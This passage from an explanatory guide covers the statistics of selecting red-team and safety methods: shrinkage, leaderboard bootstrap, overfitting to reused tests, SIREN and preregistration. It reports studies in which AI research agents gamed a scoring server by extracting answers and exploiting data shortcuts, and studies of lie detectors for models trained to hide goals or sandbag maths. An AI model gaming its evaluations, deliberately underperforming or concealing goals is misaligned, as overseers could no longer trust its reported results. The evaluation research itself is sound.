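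The VSM also depends on which variants the researchers include. Bijection learning scored 81% against Mistral-7B at a setting that, by the paper's own definition, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the "code" is ordinary English. The best of the 30 variants that change any letters scored 28%. The six variants that change none have a VSM of 0.19 on their own. A reader who saw only the 81% would credit the code with a success it may not have caused. Listing every variant's rate, as Maple and colleagues recommend, lets readers see which settings produced the high scores.

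Union Coverage has a different weakness because using 36 variants also means making 36 attempts per prompt. Maple and colleagues argue that different variants succeed on different prompts, but repeating a single variant 36 times would also succeed on more prompts than trying it once. The experiment needed that comparison to show how much the variety itself adds. The figure is still useful to a defender who wants to know which prompts are at risk from someone willing to try everything.

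### Shrinking scores towards the average

If a team has the scores of all the candidates, it can estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck and remove it. Smith and Winkler proposed doing this with Bayesian methods, which they called "disciplined skepticism". The usual form is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the group average:

shrunk score = average + B × (observed score − average)

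B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the true spread, the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates. B is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences. If B is 1, the scores contain no noise and don't change. If B is 0, the candidates are all equally good and every score moves to the average.

Suppose the ten methods average 30% and the true spread is 5 points. With 20 runs each, SE² is 105, so B = 25 / (25 + 105) = 0.19. A winner's observed rate of 46% shrinks to 30 + 0.19 × 16, or about 33%. The team should expect the winner to keep about 3 points of its 16-point lead over the average.

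The calculation is equivalent to adding 84 imaginary runs, 30% of them successful, to every record. These outweigh 20 real runs but not a thousand.

When every record has the same length, shrinkage lowers expectations but leaves the order unchanged. When lengths differ, it can change the order. The estimate for a method with 4 successes in 5 runs shrinks from 80% to 32.8%, while the estimate for one with 9 in 20 shrinks from 45% to 32.9%, leaving the two practically tied.

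The true spread is hard to estimate. One way is to subtract SE² from the variance of the observed scores and take the square root. If the ten methods had 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 successes, the variance of their rates would be 167. Subtracting 105 leaves 62, for a spread of about 8 points. If they had 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3, the variance would be only 83, which is less than noise alone would produce on average, so the estimated spread would be zero. Ten short records are too few for a reliable estimate. When the true spread is 5 points, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0 to 13. A team that has compared similar methods on earlier projects should use those results too.

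Shrinkage also assumes that the candidates are comparable. If nine methods are prompt templates and the tenth is an experienced human attacker, the templates' average is of little use in estimating the human's true rate. The formula also assumes that true rates follow a bell curve, so it will pull the estimate for a rare, exceptionally good method too far towards the rest.

In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection items, the best rewrite's real advantage over the average of its batch was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang estimated B from the loop's own logs and used it to shrink the winners' measured advantages. After this correction, the average winner's estimated advantage was within 0.6 points of its true advantage, compared with 5.0 points before. But estimates of B from any single run were imprecise, and the formula overstated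 the scores' reliability when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model uses all the data to estimate the group average, the true spread and each candidate's rate together. Unlike the simple formula, it can also account for uncertainty about the spread in its final estimates. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis in 2006.

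The UK's AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a framework for such models, because evaluation data has several levels, such as repeated runs of a question, questions within a subject and several AI models answering the same questions. According to the institute, conventional methods overfit this data and don't track uncertainty at every level.

In its 2026 guidance, NIST demonstrates a related method, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. When their assumptions hold, the mixed models give scores close to the simple averages but with narrower confidence intervals, and they also estimate how hard each question is. NIST acknowledges that the method requires more assumptions than simple averaging, although it provides some ways to check them.

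A statistical model shrinks the scores of red-team methods towards their average only if it treats the methods as a sample from a larger population. Treating the questions that way improves the error bars but does not by itself shrink the methods' scores.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package for small evaluations that uses conventional confidence intervals rather than Bayesian methods. Its developers agree that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies, but leave a Bayesian version for later.

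### Resampling a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues correct the winner's score without assuming a bell curve of true rates. Their method is a bootstrap, which treats the tasks in a test as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have included. It needs the result of every model on every task, and works as follows:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N tasks in the test, putting each one back so that it can come up again. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a test of 500 tasks.
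2. Rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner of this draw and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference is how much luck helped it in this draw.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller test has more noise, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Drawing fewer than N tasks in each bootstrap sample matters when several models are nearly tied. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws N, treats the small gaps between their scores as real, although many are noise. Smaller samples add enough noise for these models to change rank from one sample to the next.

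Xu and colleagues applied this correction to SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks and, in their snapshot, 173 entries. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

The ranking is also uncertain. In the same draws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of ranks covering at least 80% of its draws, and group entries into a tier if their ranges share a rank. The top tier had 13 of the 173 entries. Raising the coverage to 99% expanded it to 29, so the tier's size depends partly on how cautious the reader wants to be.

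The 14 leaderboards in the study measure capabilities, such as writing software or handling customer service, or the quality of answers. None ranks red-team methods or safety fixes. The corrections were larger on shorter tests, which are closer in length to those safety teams have. On two 50-task tests, the corrections lowered the leaders' scores by 3.1 and 3.9 points.

When Xu and colleagues rescored the leaders on the half of the tasks not used for ranking, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, it removed most of the average bias but reduced the typical error in an individual winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55. It can also overcorrect when one model is clearly ahead. With two models 10 points apart on 500 tasks, the real bias was less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18.

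A team with 20 items per method could follow the same steps if every method was tested on the same items. But the mathematical guarantee applies to large tests, and with 20 items the correction would be very noisy. Shrinkage with a sensible spread from earlier projects is probably better for records that short.

Both corrections assume that each score is right on average before anyone picks a winner. They can't correct for a judge that favours one method, and the bootstrap can't account for entries that nobody submitted. When the assumption fails, the error can be large. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment. A standard method that predicts each person's outcome with a statistical model still estimated gains of around 60%.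 Using separate data for choosing and scoring doesn't reliably prevent this, because the predictions are biased.

Bastani and colleagues say that the usual corrections are sound for comparing a fixed list of options by their average results, as the safety team is doing with its ten methods. The warning would apply if the team trained a model to predict which method works best on each prompt and then used similar predictions to estimate the benefit.

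### What the winner is still worth

It would be a mistake to conclude from all this that past scores are useless. If the candidates differ at all, the one with the top score is better on average than one picked at random. Hu and Tang's model gives the size of the advantage:

expected true advantage of the winner = B × κ × √(τ² + SE²)

The square root is the spread of the observed scores. Multiplying it by κ gives the expected lead of the top score over the average, and B is the share of that lead that is real. For ten methods with a true spread of 5 points and 20 runs each, the advantage is 0.19 × 1.54 × 11.4, or about 3.4 points. A team that knew every true rate and picked the best method would gain 7.7 points.

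| True spread between ten methods | Gain over a random pick, 20 runs each | 80 runs each | With perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 points | 3.4 points | 5.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 10 points | 10.7 points | 13.7 points | 15.4 points |

Short records are therefore most useful when the candidates differ a lot. Choosing on 20 runs per method achieves about 70% of the possible gain when the spread is 10 points, and about a fifth when it is 2 points. The possible gain is also small in the second case, so less is lost by choosing badly.

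*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's score from regret, the loss from picking the wrong option. In the 5-point example, the top score would average 47.5%, the winner's true rate 33.4% and the best method's true rate 37.7%. On average, the team would overestimate its winner by about 14 points but lose only about 4 by not picking the best method.

Which correction to use depends on which of these errors matters. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of randomised experiments, picking the top score limited regret best. For predicting how the winner would perform, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart. Cross-fitting picks the winner on one part of the data, scores it on another and then swaps the parts. Corrections also tend to make an estimate noisier,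 which can leave a team unable to tell whether the winner beats what it already has.

If the ten methods cost the same and the team must use one of them, it should pick the one with the top score and expect a rate of about 33%, not the observed 46%. If it already has a method with a rate of 35% over several hundred comparable runs, it should keep that one, even though the new winner's observed rate is 11 points higher.

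## Telling a good method from one fitted to its tests

The corrections for choosing the best of several methods assume that nobody changed the methods after seeing their results. In practice, developers read the failures, change the method and test it again on the same items. This can make the score far too high even if there was only one method to begin with.

### How a method comes to fit its items

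Suppose one of the safety team's ten methods is a prompt template that succeeds on 6 of 20 items. Its developer reads the 14 failures and adds a sentence that makes the template succeed on one of them but doesn't affect any other item. After ten such additions, the template succeeds on 16 of the 20 items, but its success rate on new items is still about 30%.

More runs on the same items can't reveal this overfitting, because the added sentences work every time. If the team ran the template ten times on each item, it would see about 160 successes in 200 runs. The Wilson formula, applied as though the runs were independent, would put the true rate between 74% and 85%. Twenty new items would probably reveal it, since a method with a true rate of 30% has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding on 12 or more of them. Milder overfitting is harder to detect, and the team would need about 84 new items for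 a 10-point drop to stand out at two standard errors.

A method can also end up fitted to its test items without anyone reading the failures. A developer who writes 30 versions of a template and keeps the top scorer will tend to choose wording that happens to suit those 20 items. The same thing happens to a judge when someone rewrites its instructions until it agrees with a set of human labels.

Even a total score reveals information about the individual answers. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions and test-takers see only how many they got right. Someone who changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls can work out all 20 answers in 21 submissions without learning anything about the subject.

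### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

AI agents can exploit this kind of feedback much faster than people can. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two chat replies was better, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

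PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison is loose because the agents could invent new methods.

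The 0.97 also comes from a test that the agents used throughout. The correct answers were on a separate server, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues call the test held-out but acknowledge that with unlimited scoring "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data that developers use to compare versions.

Some agents extracted answers from the scoring server by picking the five test items they were least sure of, trying both answers for each and keeping whichever raised the score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

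The agents also found shortcuts in the maths and coding data. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct, or they ran the code. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the team detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

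The researchers tested whether two of the agents' methods would carry over to the maths and coding problems. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic says is still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. It relied on the guesses the strong model made before any training, which were much worse for code. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new problems but not its design, so even these scores involve a little tuning.

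The last trial, on the production model Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary says the team tried the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe one that had scored 0.78 on the chat test, well below the best. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has tried the 0.97 method on a production model. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, and a single trial can't rule that out.

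The best method also closed most of the gap on maths problems, so it was more than a fit to the chat test. The fall to 0.47 on coding is harder to interpret, because it could come from overfitting or from the difficulty of applying any method to a new subject. Scoring the method once, at the end, on a fresh set of chat comparisons would have helped separate the two, but Wen and colleagues report no such score.

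### Ten failures and a benchmark the agents never saw

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a second study with tighter controls. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, one failure at a time. In the first study, agents had submitted predictions, which let them test answers one by one. In the second, they submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the target model's starting scores, but they never saw a test example. Another model read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

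For each failure, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero overall, so an agent couldn't top the leaderboard by fitting one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The share of the gap closed by the winning methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

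Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark for each failure. The leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark in all ten cases. If the methods had done nothing, this would happen about 1 time in 1,000, so at least some of the improvement was real. But a method could have lost most of its gain on the withheld benchmark and still beaten the untrained model.

For the final tests, the researchers picked the leading method that scored highest on the withheld benchmark. As they acknowledge, this made the benchmark a validation set, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, the automated auditing program, which holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

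The researchers also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. One set of those results is not fully independent, because it comes from the withheld benchmark, which they had used to help pick the methods. The larger models also did better in the Petri conversations, which is stronger evidence.

In a further trial on a model close to production, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions with Petri over about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because the agent was optimising against Petri, the 65% is biased upward, as any winning score is. The result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but it isn't the same kind of evidence as results on the withheld benchmarks.

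The study also compared the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person submitted an idea without seeing any scores, while the agents revised theirs after every result and reported the best of about 150. The comparison also used the benchmarks the agents had been optimising, not the withheld ones. It shows that a long search with feedback beats a single unrevised attempt, but not whether the agents have better ideas than people. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of scored attempts and compare their final choices on a benchmark neither had used.

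The controls reduced gaming but did not end it. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in ten it had built training data to imitate a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

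### Lie detectors and a new kind of lie

The two studies of automated researchers provide little evidence about methods that work on new items but fail on a new kind of case. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which provides more, tested four lie detectors, or methods for telling whether a language model believes what it says. Two were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A third asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looked for a pattern in how likely it was to say yes. The fourth was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning.

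The researchers first told models to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly. They tuned the detectors on one set of prompts and questions and tested them on a held-out set. Then they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately doing badly at maths, and to deny it when asked. These are planted faults, but here the researchers also checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models knew they were lying.

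The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
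|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A team choosing by balanced accuracy on prompted lies would have ranked the Did-You-Lie probe last of the three, but it came first on the trained models. The language model that read the tested model's reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues say this score is partly an artefact, because they had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed, which are the ones such a detector should catch.

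Part of the fall comes from the cutoff score above which an answer counts as a lie. The researchers set each cutoff so that the detector would flag about 1% of ordinary chat answers. At that cutoff, the Apollo probe was barely better than guessing on the trained models, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. A team with some labelled examples from the new kind of case could recover part of the loss by resetting the cutoff.

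The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the gender models' behaviour with written instructions instead of training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on this version, so training seems to explain why it did worse on the trained models. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored close to chance even on the instructed version, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it.

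Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on some of the same models. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 different sources, far more varied than the questions about cities behind the Did-You-Lie probe. Their "axial" probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model across the whole of the last exchange. These are the AUROCs for the two studies' best probes:

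| Hidden behaviour | Did-You-Lie probe, June | Axial probe, October |
|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours adapted from AuditBench | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Belief about the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Deliberately poor maths | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The June figures are averages over two base models, while the October figures come only from the newer one. The questions and the honest answers also differ. The October probe's input included the model's reasoning, and both studies used only lies where that reasoning showed the hidden goal.

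Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a harder version with the reasoning removed, and added an eighth model that they had trained. The probe's median AUROC was 0.91. At a cutoff that flagged no more than 2% of honest answers, it caught a median of 40% of lies, ranging from 5% for the maths model to 94% for the eighth model. A much simpler method, asking the model whether it had been truthful and measuring how likely it was to say no, also had a median AUROC of 0.91.

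The probe still performed poorly on the maths model, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the model's deliberately poor maths earlier in the conversation. They suggest that without the example the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after the probe had failed, so it needs testing on models they haven't already studied.

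The June result therefore applied only to those particular detectors and didn't show that trained lies can't be detected. It isn't clear how much of the later gain came from the more varied training data. Simple one-layer probes trained on the same transcripts reached medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. That leaves a large share of the improvement to be explained by the axial probe's design, and Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated the effects of the remaining differences.

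### Keeping items and kinds of case back

The basic remedy is to hold out some of the test items, usually a random share, and score the finished method on them once. If a team uses the held-out items to choose among several methods, it needs another untouched set to estimate how well the winner will do, as Chen and colleagues did with Petri.

A method fitted to its tests can also do well on new items if they share the features it exploits. In the first Anthropic study, the coding test problems were harder than the training problems, and the maths test problems came from a different source. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on both. The lie detectors passed tests with new questions and new instructions to lie, but failed on models that had learned to lie in training.

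So a team should also hold back whole kinds of case, such as a category of harm, a language, a target model or a way of planting faults. A random split won't do this. In AuditBench, for example, each behaviour appears in four of the 56 models. If a team divides the models into two random halves, a model in the test half has an 89% chance of sharing its behaviour with at least one model in the other half. Holding back all the models for four behaviours would be a much better test of whether a tool finds faults it hasn't met before. The result would be less precise, though, because those 16 models may give little more information than four independent cases.

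No fixed set of test cases can measure how well a method works against an opponent who studies it. Defences that passed fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted their attacks to those defences.

Limiting feedback slows overfitting while development continues. A team can cap the number of scored submissions, report scores only in coarse steps or announce a new score only when it beats the old one by a clear margin. If the team reports only improvements of three or more items on a 20-item test, changing one answer at a time no longer reveals whether each change was right. But Wen and colleagues found that caps stopped their agents' tricks only at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any higher, more practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the tricks came back. A team that limits feedback therefore still needs a final held-out test.

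### SIREN step by step

A team with a moderate number of items may not want to spend half of them on choosing a method and the other half on scoring it, since the result depends on which items land in which half. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN that repeats the split many times:

1. Finish all tuning and freeze a shortlist of candidates. Nobody may change them afterwards.
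2. Take a pool of items that the tuning never used.
3. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Score every candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
5. Score every candidate on the held-out half and take the average using those weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 (ten times in the main experiments) and average the results.
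7. For a confidence interval, estimate how much each item contributed to the final figure, both through the weights and through the held-out scores. Multiply these contributions by random numbers, add them up, and repeat 2,000 times to see how much the total varies.

If candidate k scores s_k on the scoring half, its weight is

weight of k = exp(s_k / τ) / sum of exp(s_j / τ) over all candidates j

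The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top scorer. Zhang and colleagues use τ = 1, which spreads the weights fairly evenly when scores run from 0 to 1. Two candidates that score 50% and 30% get weights of 55% and 45%. The result is close to a plain average of the shortlist, which is little use to a team that will deploy only the winner. With τ = 0.05, the weights would be 98% and 2%.

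Zhang and colleagues prefer smooth weights to picking the top scorer outright. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't cover outright picks, because when candidates are nearly tied, one item can change the winner and make the result jump. In their simulations, intervals based on outright winners contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights.

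The guarantee also requires that the items be independent draws from the population the team cares about, that the pool be large compared with the number of candidates, and that the shortlist not depend on the pool in any way. The interval applies only to the search the team ran, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the whole search.

In tests on maths and law questions with 11 open models, reporting the winner's score on the same items used to pick it overstated the result by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. SIREN's average errors ranged from −0.20 to +0.08 points. Both sets of errors are measured against the result that SIREN's own weighting would give over a very large number of splits, which favours SIREN. That result is close to an average of the shortlist, so part of the winner's "error" is the top candidate's real advantage over that average.

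A team that will use only one method may be better served by a simpler variant, in which it picks the top scorer on one half of the items, records that method's score on the other half, and averages over many splits. This estimates how well a method chosen on half the items does on new ones. Zhang and colleagues included this variant as a comparison. In any version, repeated splits add no new data, so with 20 items, each half has only ten, and a hundred splits would still use the same 20. Splitting also can't reveal that the whole pool is of the wrong kind.

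### How much harm reuse does

Two large studies found less overfitting from reused tests than many researchers had feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been reusing for years, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each gain on the old images went with a somewhat larger gain on the new ones. If the newer models had improved mainly by fitting the old images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

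*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) looked at more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Scores on the two sets were mostly close, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

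These results should reassure anyone choosing from a large benchmark, but picking the best score overstates performance much more on a small one. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. Suppose someone tries 1,000 equally good candidates, each with a true rate of 30%. The best score will be about 0.7 percentage points too high on 50,000 independent items, and more than 30 points too high on 20. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, the overstatement likewise almost vanished with the largest selection set.

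Kaggle entrants were also mostly humans with a limited number of submissions, and they had a reason to avoid overfitting because unseen data decided the prizes. An agent that can query a scoring server for hundreds of hours, and will extract individual answers if it can, is far more likely to overfit a test.

The image studies also compared models across a wide range of accuracy. When candidates are far apart, their ranking can stay the same despite a good deal of overfitting, but safety teams often choose between methods that differ by a few points.

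The 2019 results are less reassuring about new kinds of case. Even a careful attempt to recreate ImageNet's test set lowered every model's score by more than ten points, although reuse seems to have caused little of the fall. The lie detectors' drop on trained models also came from a change in the cases rather than from reuse, since the researchers had tuned the detectors on separate items. For a team that compares a couple of dozen versions on several hundred varied items, reuse is probably a smaller risk than a next release that fails in a way the items don't cover. For a team with 20 items and a developer who edits the method after every result, the score on those items is almost no guide to the score on new ones.

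## Running a selection trial and deciding from it

A team can't remove the luck and overfitting from old records, but it can compare its candidates in its own trial. The trial will be reliable only if the team makes good decisions before it sees any results.

### Writing the plan down

The plan should settle these points:

- the candidates, with their exact versions and settings
- the target, the held-out items and the number of attempts per item
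- the score, including the judge, its cutoff and the program that reads its answers
- the smallest difference that would change the team's choice, such as 10 points
- the number of runs, and when the team may look at the results or stop
- the decision rule, including what to do if the top methods are too close to separate

Small details of scoring can decide a result. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, attacked judge models that give a rating from 1 to 10 in double brackets. Under the simplest prompt layout, 81% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded when the scoring program read the first bracketed number in the judge's answer. When they repeated the attack search with a program that read the last number, 1% succeeded. A team that chose between these programs after seeing the scores could have reported either rate.

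Preregistration means committing publicly to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other reasonable choices. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. Without preregistration, a researcher could report three models that show the effect and leave out the others.

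In a selection trial, a registered plan stops the team from switching judges, dropping awkward items or giving extra runs to a favoured candidate that is behind. Vaccaro argues that registration matters more when experiments are cheap, because nothing else limits the search for a good result. She is replying to some economists who have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Her argument seems right for red teaming, where trying another prompt variant costs almost nothing.

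A researcher can still try several versions of an analysis first and register only the one that worked. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which helps only if they answer honestly. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, since nobody can tune an analysis to a model that doesn't exist yet. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models, in two tasks where there was no real effect. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it produced none on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered test, six of seven false findings disappeared on the next model.

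The 72.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 69% of purely lucky findings would disappear on the next model. A set-up counted as a false finding on that task if it gave the desired answer for at least 53% of about 100 pairs of food diaries, when the true rate was 50%. Coin tosses would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold and also tested stricter ones.

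A safety team can often use the same idea, because it chooses a method before it receives the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls preregistration best practice and says evaluators should approve the experiments before they start setting up the model. That guidance doesn't cover red teaming, but its advice doesn't depend on the kind of test. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for AI evaluations that a team could adapt. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues did not require preregistration at the time, so a team should not assume that a published method had a registered plan.

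### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For two methods with true rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate items, the number of runs each method needs is

n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p̄ is the average of the two rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For rates of 30% and 40%, the formula gives (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.01, or about 356 independent runs per method. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 82 runs per method, and telling 30% from 35% takes nearly 1,400.

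These figures are for one planned comparison. Testing every pair among eight methods takes 28 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

Few safety teams can afford this, but they may not need to. The formula tells a team how many runs it needs to claim that one method is better. Picking the better method takes far fewer:

| Runs per method, true rates 30% and 40% | Chance of a significant difference | Chance that the better method scores higher (ties split evenly) |
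|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 75% |
| 100 | 32% | 93% |
| 160 | 47% | 97% |
| 356 | 80% | over 99% |

If the two methods cost the same and the team has to use one of them, a trial with 100 runs of each is a good guide, even though it usually won't produce a statistically significant result. Requiring significance makes sense when switching is expensive.

### Testing every method on the same items

If one method gets easier items than another, the difference in difficulty adds noise to the comparison. Giving all the methods the same items removes that noise. Miller recommends analysing the difference between two methods' scores on each item, and calls the gain in precision "free".

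For pass-or-fail results, let b be the share of items on which only method A succeeds and c the share on which only method B does. The estimated difference is b − c, and its standard error is

SE(paired) = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the team runs methods A and B on the same 100 items. Both succeed on 25, only A on 15, only B on 5, and neither on 55. A scores 40% and B 30%. The paired standard error is √(0.19 / 100), or 4.4 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points. If the same scores had come from two separate sets of 100 items, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the interval would run from −3 to 23.

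Only the 20 items on which the methods disagree help show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. This exact calculation is more reliable than the interval when there are few disagreements.

At this level of agreement, 80% power takes about 150 items if both methods are tested on the same ones, compared with about 350 per method on separate items. The saving depends on how strongly the methods' results correlate across items. Here the correlation is 0.58, which is high for two different attacks. At a correlation of zero, pairing would save nothing. The team can run a small pilot to estimate how often the methods disagree before fixing the size of the trial.

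### Items, repeats and complete re-runs

A team can use its runs for more items, for repeated attempts at the same items or for complete re-runs of a method's search. In Miller's example with 198 items, a difference must be about 13 points to be detected with 80% power. Running each item ten times reduces this minimum to about 7.5 points. By the same formula, using those runs for 1,980 different items would reduce it to 4.2 points.

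Gros and Gleave tested whether placing untrusted text inside a fake tool result protects a judge from manipulation. They repeated the whole search for attacks many times to average out lucky searches. For each combination of judge model, task and prompt layout, three attacker models each ran six searches with different random seeds. Each search made seven attempts to improve an attack on 20 items, and Gros and Gleave then scored its best attack on 60 new items.

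They calculated confidence intervals with a nested bootstrap, which resamples at more than one level:

1. For each attacker model, draw six of its six searches at random, with replacement.
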